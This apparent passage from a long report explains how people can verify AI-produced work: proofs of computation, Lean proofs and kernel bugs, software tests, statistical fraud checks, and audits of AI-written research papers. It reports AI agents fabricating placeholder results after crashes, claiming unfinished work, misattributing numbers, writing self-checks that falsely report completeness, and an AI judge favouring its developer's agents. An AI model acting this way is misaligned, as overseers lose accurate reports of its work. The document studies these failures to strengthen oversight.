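If a company keeps its weights secret, its customers can't use the first three methods, although an auditor with access to the weights could. The systems in the last row are complicated, so bugs are a serious concern. Anthropic's team proved in the proof checker Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that implement it.

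### What the program leaves out

A proof of computation shows that a stated program ran on stated inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, the numbers might be 2 and 3, or 6 and 4,294,967,295. The second pair works because the program uses 32-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 4,294,967,295. Someone who assumed the secret numbers were small could therefore be wrong, even though the program ran exactly as written.

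The hospital could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose it could get a proof covering all sixty training runs. Nobody could then feasibly make up the scores. But if the agent had rewritten the scoring script, the new script would be part of the program, and the proof would still be valid. It would also be valid if somebody had deleted the weekend clinics from the records before the runs. The analyst can prevent both by writing the scoring script herself and publishing a hash of the original records before the agent starts. She still needs a good measure and accurate records.

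Proofs that cover only the language model leave out even more. Song says his system doesn't try to guarantee that information from outside tools is true. If a tool gives an agent a false log, a proof can show that the advertised model read the log and wrote the report, but the report will still be wrong. A model can also make up results, and its provider can still give a valid proof that the model produced them.

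### Checking international agreements

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that rival countries might combine. Three are technical: security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to hide something.

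Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a version for countries that don't trust each other's chips. Taps inside a data center would send inspectors only hashes of the traffic. The inspectors could later pick random stretches, and the owner would have to supply the original data for a rerun in a sealed room on site. Cryptographic proofs could replace the reruns if the computation needed to produce them falls far enough.

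The plan doesn't cover data centers that the inspectors don't know about. Inspectors would also need a way to interpret mismatched hashes, which could be caused by cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation, but it won't deter anyone if they accept every excuse.

Baker and colleagues point out that countries would also have to agree on the right technical rules. Inspectors might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model's training used fewer than a given number of operations, or that the model scored below a given level on a test of dangerous abilities. But no proof about the computation can establish whether a model that meets those limits is safe enough to release.

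## Formal proofs and software tests

A cryptographic proof can establish that a program ran, but not that its output is true. For a mathematical theorem, a program can check the conclusion itself. A *proof assistant* is software for writing theorems and proofs in a language so precise that a program can check every step. OpenAI and Anthropic have used the proof assistant Lean to check results their AI models found.

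### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, each statement describes a type of object, and proving the statement means constructing an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, the first of A and the second of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", someone writes a function that takes such a pair and returns its parts in reverse order. Lean then checks that the first part of the result is a proof of B and the second a proof of A. Lean would reject a function that returned the pair unchanged.

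A small program called the *kernel* does this checking and, according to The Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, does nothing else. People rarely write out every step themselves and instead use *tactics*, programs that look for the steps. A bug in a tactic does no harm because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same is true of a mistake by an AI model that writes a proof.

Faking a proof of a true theorem requires finding a proof, which is the work itself. If the theorem is false, no proof will pass unless the checker or the statement is flawed. A proof that passes is as good as any other, however the worker found it, but it is poor evidence of effort or origin because the worker may have copied it.

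Checking can also take very little of a person's time. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post quoted on the website Tildes, a mathematician recalls receiving a 12-page account of a counterexample that an AI model had found in July 2026. The mathematician refused to read AI-generated mathematics in prose and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, the mathematician received a 1,076-line file written by another model, looked through it to make sure it wouldn't delete anything, and ran Lean on it. Within five minutes, the mathematician had also confirmed that the theorem's statement used only concepts from Lean's standard mathematical library.

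### What the kernel can't check

That last step matters because the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version has "odd" instead of "prime", Lean will accept a very short proof, because any even number n is 1 + (n − 1). The resulting theorem is true, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

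A problem with the definitions is harder to notice, because the statement can look right. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. It will therefore accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero. Someone who reads the minus sign in the ordinary way will think Lean has confirmed something false.

A proof can also depend on assumptions that its author added. Lean lets users declare *axioms*, which it accepts without proof, and mark unfinished steps with "sorry". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which need the stricter checks.

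| Check | What it catches | What the overseer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Gaps in the theorem's own proof | Every library the proof uses |
| A list of the axioms used | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere the proof depends on | That no library has slipped a theorem past the kernel |
| lean4checker, which runs the kernel again on the saved proof | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | That nobody has tampered with the saved files or changed how Lean reads the statement |
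| comparator, which matches the proof against a statement the overseer supplies | A changed statement, or code that attacks the overseer's computer | The overseer's own statement, the kernel and comparator itself |

In July 2026, a false proof got past even the strictest check. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted because of a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan isolated the bug on July 28, and the developers released a fix an hour after the report.

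The bug made it possible to prove anything, even with comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Nanoda, an independent checker, had a different bug instead, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model (*Lean 4.32.1*). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside the kernel that made Lean show a nonsensical proof as checked.

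For a false theorem, then, F is the effort needed to find an unknown bug in the kernel, and AI is making bugs easier to find. But AI also helps the developers find them first, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. Using several checkers raises F further, because a forger has to fool all of them. The Lean Kernel Arena tests whether such checkers wrongly accept invalid proofs. A mistake in the theorem's statement is probably a greater risk than a kernel bug, since it can happen by accident and every checker will pass it.

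### Proofs in prose

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. A false step can look just like a step the author thought too obvious to explain.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of a true theorem with a wrong written proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof is that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and neither factor is negative. It reads smoothly, but at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked ChatGPT-6 to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result.

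A Lean proof of an important result may also not verify every step in the paper. In 2026 OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reported that Lean's certification "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found steps where the Lean version differs from OpenAI's paper. One estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function in the paper and five in the Lean version. The Lean version also replaces another estimate with a different one and proves it by a different method. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate can't rely on Lean for it.

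They attribute these mismatches to how an AI system translates. It revises the Lean proof until Lean accepts it, so repairing the original argument or replacing it counts as success. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than predicting whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for every program. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't prevent an expert from working out what one theorem means.

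Without a formal version, the experts have to check everything. In May 2026, OpenAI published a prose proof disproving the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. As with the hospital's forty pages, F is low for readers who check less thoroughly than those mathematicians did.

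### What readers had to check in 2026

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July with Anthropic's Claude Fable, was one of the easiest results of the year to check. The conjecture held that a map that turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication is always reversible if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. The counterexample turns three numbers into three others, and its determinant is always −2. But it turns three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), into the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it isn't reversible.

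A reader can check those three points by hand in a few minutes, and the determinant takes a little longer. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, so C is tiny here. The search was still hard, and Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map because roughly 1,300 coefficients have to cancel. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

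The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI released on November 24, can't be checked this way. The conjecture was that for flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is never more than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts hadn't read the proof when she wrote *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but said, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." According to an answer she got from an AI model, the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten quintillion digits. Nobody could write that shape down, so readers depend on the proof. Because Lean checks the proof, they only need to make sure that the formal statement is the conjecture's negation.

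Understanding the proof is a separate job. Kalai, who had led a collaborative attempt on the problem in 2010, reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that a colleague was planning an online seminar on the new results.

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, and the proof was formalized in Lean a day later. The conjecture's statement depends on technical measures of a function's size and smoothness, so readers have more definitions to check than for the Jacobian counterexample. OpenAI called this and other manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and said it had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

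Reading the formal statements still takes much less time than reading whole papers. For one release of ten results, someone checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. But many AI results have no formal version. When OpenAI released 719 manuscripts in October, about 42% of the main results had been put into Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*).

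In early December, OpenAI released six papers and 296 Lean files with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as a sphere is equivalent to the standard one. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* that there was at first no public record of anyone running Lean on the files. Until someone does, formal code is no better than prose as evidence. Later the same day, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reported that Lean had accepted the main theorem, with no gaps and only the standard axioms.

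The theorem is that at least one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers make further claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and they use different arguments from the Lean proof. Topologists therefore have to check those claims themselves.

### Software tests

Most programs have no formal proof. Instead, programmers write tests, each of which runs the program on a particular input and compares the output with the right answer. Passing a test is little evidence that the program works on inputs nobody tried, and there are usually far too many to try. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

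Suppose an agent has to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028. A function that just checks whether the year is divisible by 4 will pass, but it is wrong about 2100, 2200 and 2300, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A function that stores the four expected answers will also pass, though it is useless for every other year. Passing these tests therefore doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate shortcut, or either of them from a correct program.

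Adding random tests helps, but less than one might expect. The divisible-by-4 rule is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a test of 100 random years has a 47% chance of missing the error. Eigner and colleagues cite a case where researchers made the tests in a standard programming benchmark more thorough, and a substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had passed then failed. This doesn't show how many of the models had tailored their code to the tests and how many had made mistakes.

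An overseer can raise F by choosing the tests after the agent delivers the code, as with the random numbers in Freivalds' check. Stored answers are then useless, but the overseer needs a way to recognize correct output for inputs whose answers nobody has worked out in advance. This is easy for some tasks, such as sorting a list, where the overseer can check that each item is at least as large as the one before it and that the output contains the same items as the input. Without the second check, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

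The same kind of omission can leave bugs in a formally verified program. A discussion shared by bumbledraven (2026) describes a test of a program for compressed files that had been verified in Lean. The tester found two bugs, both outside the part the proofs covered. One occurred in a situation where nobody had specified what the program should do. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs. Testing found these bugs because it runs the whole system, including the parts that nobody thought to describe.

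### The claim and the check

Eigner and colleagues propose a framework for checking AI-produced research of any kind. They distinguish the *claim* (what the author states), the *artifact* (what a tool runs), and the *verdict* (what the tool returns). A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artifact, but it can't show that the artifact matches the claim.

In the hospital's case, the claim is about method seven, the artifact is the code, and the verdict is the table of scores. If the agent has rewritten the scoring script to count any missed appointment that month, the table correctly reports what the script computes, but those scores don't measure what the claim is about.

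The framework's main safeguard is to fix the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an AI system can't replace a claim with one that is easier to confirm. Each tool's version of a claim must come directly from that list, not from another tool's code, which might contain a misreading. Someone then translates each version back into plain words and compares it with the original. If a claim has two possible meanings, the system checks both and leaves the choice to a person.

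Eigner and colleagues tried the tool-checking stage on two mathematical claims. One was that the largest value of xe^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. Lean and the mathematics program Wolfram Language both refuted the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and confirmed that it rounds to 0.37, but only the paper's author knows which version was meant. A third program, MATLAB, couldn't settle either version.

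The framework also includes *perturbation tests*, in which an auditor changes something that should affect the result and repeats the check. The hospital's analyst could leave the predictions unchanged, move each missed appointment in the records to another of the same patient's appointments that month, and run the scoring script again. An honest script would give noticeably different scores, because many correct predictions would now be wrong. The rewritten script would give the same scores as before, because each patient would still have missed an appointment in the same month.

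Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how often the framework catches errors, and they didn't run the full audit on their own example. The same AI system also wrote the versions for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time. The tools' results would then agree, and only a person who knew what the claim meant would notice the mistake.

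## Numbers in data sets and in papers written by AI agents

Sometimes an overseer receives only a table of numbers, with no program to run or proof to check. The overseer can still detect a forgery, because real measurements constrain each other in ways that a forger can easily overlook. Statisticians have used these constraints to expose several frauds committed by people. The same checks work less well on data made by AI, and they miss most of the errors in papers that AI agents write.

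### Averages that can't exist

Suppose a paper reports that 17 people rated a service in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that their average rating was 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 17. The closest possible averages are 59/17, which rounds to 3.47, and 60/17, which rounds to 3.53, so no set of ratings could have produced 3.48. This check is called the GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017.

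With 17 answers, only 17 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible averages, so a made-up average has a 17% chance of passing. The chance that ten made-up averages all pass is about 1 in 50 million. The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 50 answers, half of all two-decimal values are possible, and with 100 or more they all are.

Brown and Heathers applied the test to 71 psychology papers, and about half contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 of the papers and received nine data sets, each of which confirmed an error. But an average can look impossible without being made up, for example if two people skipped a question and the paper still gives the full number of participants.

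The program statcheck looks for a different contradiction. Psychologists often report a test statistic together with a *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Since the p-value follows from the statistic, statcheck can recalculate it. For example, a z statistic of 1.80 gives a p-value of 0.07, so a reported value of 0.04 would be wrong. That error would matter because researchers commonly treat anything below 0.05 as a finding. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that ran statcheck on some 250,000 p-values and found at least one mismatch in about half of the papers.

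Because honest mistakes are so common, a failed check is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 2% of papers contain invented data and all of them fail the check, while half of the other papers also fail. Only about 4% of the papers that fail would contain invented data.

### Frauds that statistics exposed

Overly regular data are better evidence of invention. In a randomized trial, patients get their treatments at random, so the groups always differ a little. If two groups have 30 patients each, and ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, their average ages will typically differ by about three years.

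The anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii published trials for about two decades. In 2000 other anaesthetists told a journal that his results were "incredibly nice", but he kept publishing. In 2012 John Carlisle analyzed 168 of his trials and showed that the patients' average ages, weights and other measurements didn't vary as they should under random assignment. That year the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists concluded that 172 of his papers contained fabricated data.

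The psychologist Uri Simonsohn described two more cases in 2013. In one of them, the groups' averages differed widely, but their standard deviations were almost identical. With 15 people in a group, the measured standard deviation typically differs from the true one by almost a fifth, so the standard deviations of several groups should rarely be this close. People who invent data tend to think hard about the averages, which determine the finding, and may forget that the spread also varies by chance.

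In 2021 Simonsohn and his colleagues at the blog Data Colada published evidence of fabrication in a well-known study of honesty on car-insurance forms. Real drivers cluster around a typical mileage, and a few drive much further. In this data set, all mileages from 0 to 50,000 were about equally common, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The analysis could show that the mileages were made up but couldn't identify who had done it.

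All these checks tested a property that the forger hadn't thought to imitate.

### Data sets made by AI

In November 2023, Andrea Taloni and two fellow ophthalmologists had the language model GPT-4 make up a clinical trial comparing two operations for an eye disease. They told the model which operation should do better. It produced records for 300 fictional patients showing that result, which real trials don't support.

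The journal *Nature* asked two biostatisticians to examine the data, and they found clear signs that it was made up. Many patients had names that didn't fit their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Measurements of patients' eyes before surgery also didn't correlate with those taken afterwards. In real patients they usually do, because an eye that is unusually bad before surgery tends to be worse than average afterwards, but someone who fills in each column separately won't reproduce that correlation.

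In a 2025 follow-up, Taloni and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, make 12 data sets for fictional eye studies. They found signs of fabrication, such as first appointments that fell on a weekend, in 103 of 304 checks (34%). They then told the model in writing how to avoid these faults and had it make 12 more data sets. This time they found signs of fabrication in only 14 of 304 checks (5%).

GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026. A current agent can write the checks, run them on its draft and correct whatever fails. A forger with genuine records can do even better by fitting a statistical model to them and drawing new patients from it. The correlations then come from real patients, just as a weather emulator's realism comes from past simulations.

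### What a published check is worth

As with cryptographic proofs, a forger who can run a check can keep trying until a fake passes. Even if the check catches 999 of every 1,000 fake data sets, a program that makes and tests 100 a second will find one that passes in about ten seconds.

Running many checks together helps less than it might seem to, because a forger can repair a data set piece by piece. The forger can fix the last digits of the ages without touching the eye measurements, and move the weekend appointments without touching either. Passing twenty checks might therefore take only about twenty times as much work as passing one. A hash puzzle can't be solved piece by piece, because any change to the input scrambles the whole output, so getting the first ten zeros right doesn't help with the eleventh.

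GRIM is even easier to pass, because the forger can invent 17 whole numbers and calculate their average, as the hospital's forger did with 60 scores.

A secret check stays useful for a while, but an investigator who uses it to accuse someone of fraud has to explain the evidence, and the next forger can read the explanation. A published check still catches honest mistakes and careless forgers. It also catches papers that came out before it did, since Fujii, for example, couldn't go back and make the data in his old trials more irregular.

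Even perfect internal checks would show only that the numbers could have come from a real study. To find out whether they did, the overseer has to compare them with something outside the data set, such as the clinic's appointment records or the files an experiment produced.

### Agents that fill in missing results

AI agents can now produce the whole paper as well as the data. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that generates papers for about $15 each and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

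In *MLR-Bench*, an early test of papers written by AI agents, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of an actual experiment. The often-quoted figure of 80% is only a rough estimate because it comes from these ten tasks.

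According to the agent's logs, this tended to happen when a program crashed or lacked software it needed. The agent then generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions explicitly prohibited fabrication.

Human reviewers caught some of the fabrications by reading only the papers. One pointed out that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored close to 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs caught more. If the paper had reported 0.5, the human reviewer would have missed the fabrication, but the logs would still have shown that the experiment never ran.

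### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues published *Into the Unknown*, a much larger test of newer agents. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nobody had published these follow-ups, so the agents couldn't copy an answer. The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to achieve.

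Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction, and a list of requirements. One requirement was that the numbers in its own paper must trace to log entries. The agents had internet access, no time limit, and up to five further rounds to review and improve their work. Together they ran for 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours per paper.

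OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged every paper four times against a detailed list of criteria, and a criterion counted as met if at least three of the four judgments agreed that it was. There were three conditions:

- *Integrity*: the paper is honest about the work, its numbers match the records, and the method it describes matches the code.
- *Completeness*: the paper comes with all the required files and records.
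- *Sufficiency*: the work meets the standard the scientist set.

Only 21 of the 135 papers met every integrity criterion. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six agents wrote none. One of the 21, by GPT-6 Astra, was also complete. None met the scientist's standard, so none passed all three conditions.

Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, the most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. Only two presented hardcoded results as if a program had computed them. (A paper could have several of these problems.)

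The pass rate is so low partly because a paper fails if it misses any one of its roughly 18 integrity criteria. An agent that failed each criterion 5% of the time, independently, would produce a passing paper about 40% of the time. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21. But the same three agents wrote all 31, so the strict rule doesn't explain why none of the other six agents' papers passed.

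Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the same schedule, so it reported "41/41" complete even though four planned experiments were missing.

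### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the files that Lee and colleagues had released to test whether the agents had made up most of the bad numbers. They began with the 540 judgments of the 135 papers. Criteria about whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, those about whether numbers could be traced failed 38% of the time, and those about hardcoded values failed only 1% of the time. Typical failures were a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and one that claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

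They then took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each one by hand.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files contain this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software misread it | 45 |

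Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers in these papers were real values from the wrong source.

One paper gave a standard deviation from a different experiment as the new method's error. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for the new method, but that was the score of the baseline, the older method it was supposed to beat. A third said that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step took. Even the six numbers that weren't in the files may not have been made up, since some came from earlier publications and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

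However, the four-in-five figure probably overstates how much of this is misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also took reported numbers, changed their last digits slightly so that they were certainly wrong, and searched the files for them. They found a match for 88%, because the files contain so many numbers. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and invented numbers matched equally often, about 47 would have turned up in the files by chance, and 47 did. The 1.57 could easily be such a coincidence.

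The individual examples are more convincing than the proportion. When a baseline's score is printed as the new method's score, chance is a hard explanation to accept, especially if the two match to four digits. The failed criteria also suggest that agents ran real experiments and described them inaccurately. But an invented number and a misattributed one can look the same in the files, so nobody can work out from the files alone exactly how many there are of each.

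A paper can also misreport the work behind its numbers. Half of the 135 papers claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. If an agent runs nine repetitions but reports the average as coming from ten, that average may be in the files even though the tenth repetition is made up.

Misattribution and invention call for different remedies. Misattribution should become much rarer if a program, instead of the agent, copies each result from the files into the paper. That wouldn't stop an agent that invents the files too.

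### Tracing a number to its source

Automatically searching the agent's files for each number in the paper is almost useless against misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. In two samples, this search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that looks at what each number is supposed to describe. It works like this:

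1. Take a number from the paper, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, use the row label, column heading and caption.
2. Search the result files for values that round to it, leaving out large blocks of raw data. The paper itself, the code and the agent's notes don't count as evidence.
3. Score each match by how many words its label shares with the words around the number in the paper.
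4. Repeat the search with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys. Certify the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

The score is s/√(c × d), where s is the number of words shared by the paper's context and the label, c is the number of words in the context, and d is the number of distinct words in the two combined. For example, if a nine-word context and a four-word label share three words, they have ten distinct words in all, and the score is 3/√(9 × 10), or about 0.32.

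In one of the papers, half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contain the value 0.87487 with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was to a configuration setting and scored 0.11, so the checker rejected the number.

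The checker certified 85 of the hand-labelled numbers, and people had judged 78 of those (92%) to be traceable. It certified only 1.3% of a separate set of deliberately wrong numbers. The trade-off is that it certified only about 23% of all the numbers.

An estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside for the final test, and 72% were in the sample they had used during development. An overseer who treated every uncertified number as invented would therefore be wrong about most of them. Some traceable numbers went uncertified because a sentence contained so many results that the words around each number matched poorly, and others because the files held a grid of similar values with similar labels, so the decoys scored just as well.

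A language model given the same evidence recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among numbers not used to tune either method, the two accepted 52 of the same numbers, and 51 of those were traceable. So it makes sense to use the checker to certify the numbers it can, and a language model to sort the rest for a person to review.

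The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the research team assigned them, and they agreed on 94% of the numbers they both labelled, after one of them had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When that person relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% of the new labels matched the originals.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on all the papers it could handle, which came to 99 papers with 14,577 numbers.

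| Agent | Papers that met every integrity criterion, out of 15 | Integrity criteria met | Numbers the checker certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
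| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because the AI judge rated it about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol, while the checker certified few of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked mainly at the headline results, since it had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, and that Opus 5.5 reports those results correctly but is less careful with the rest. Another possible reason for the low count is that Opus 5.5 writes sentences packed with numbers, which the checker handles badly.

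The checker is meant to catch careless reporting. A forger could invent results, save them in a clearly labeled file, and write the paper from that file. The checker would probably certify a larger share of the numbers in that paper than in most honest papers. Its certificates are only as reliable as the files, and they prove little if the agent is dishonest, unless someone else controls the log.

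### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent in *Into the Unknown*, so the results may depend on the choice of judge. The scientists who had set the problems read a selection of the papers, and Lee and colleagues found that the judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. This supports the judge's verdicts on scientific merit, but it doesn't test its verdicts on integrity, which depend on what is in the files.

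Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra, the original judge, had passed six. Seven papers passed only with Claude and one only with GPT-6 Astra.

This wasn't because the judges were erratic, since each gave nearly the same answers when it judged a paper again. But the two agreed with each other on only about 81% of the integrity criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient overall, and most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. It failed them on 8% of criteria, while GPT-6 Astra failed them on 17%. With so few papers, Claude's extra leniency towards Anthropic's agents could be chance.

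Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, then Anthropic's, then those with open weights. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than the figure of 21 papers out of 135, which might have been much higher with another judge. Nobody has checked the disagreements to see which judge was right more often.

### Scores that don't reproduce

Rerunning the code is a stricter test than searching the files, but a failed rerun doesn't prove that the numbers were invented either. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, May 2026) reports an audit of 75 papers by five AI research systems, one of which was the team's own. Each system had written 15 papers about problems in computer engineering, such as how to route data between cloud providers at the lowest cost. The team reran the programs behind 12 papers from each system and left out the other three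 because their scores depended on the computer's speed.

| System | Scores that reproduced, out of 12 | Papers whose described method matched the code, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 | 3 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 | 12 |
| DeepScientist | 11 | 5 |
| ScientistOne | 12 | 14 |

In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the paper reported a real score from a different stage of the work. For example, one program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment with a modified version. The part of the system that wrote the paper had access to results from every stage and tended to pick a favorable one, though in one case it picked a score lower than the correct one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same failure, but here the source of the number is known.

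The other failures had more ordinary causes. Two of AI Scientist-v2's programs adjusted themselves only when one setting was on, and it was off during the rerun. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because they needed files the system hadn't included, and others had used a slightly different version of the scoring program. Meng and colleagues traced none of these failures to an invented score, though an overseer who saw only that five scores in twelve reproduced might suspect that many were invented.

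Reproducible scores don't guarantee that the rest of a paper is accurate. DeepScientist's scores almost always reproduced, but two thirds of its papers described a method different from the one in the code, and about a fifth of its references didn't match any real publication. The one ScientistOne paper that didn't match its code described a search guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed set of routing rules that used no language model.

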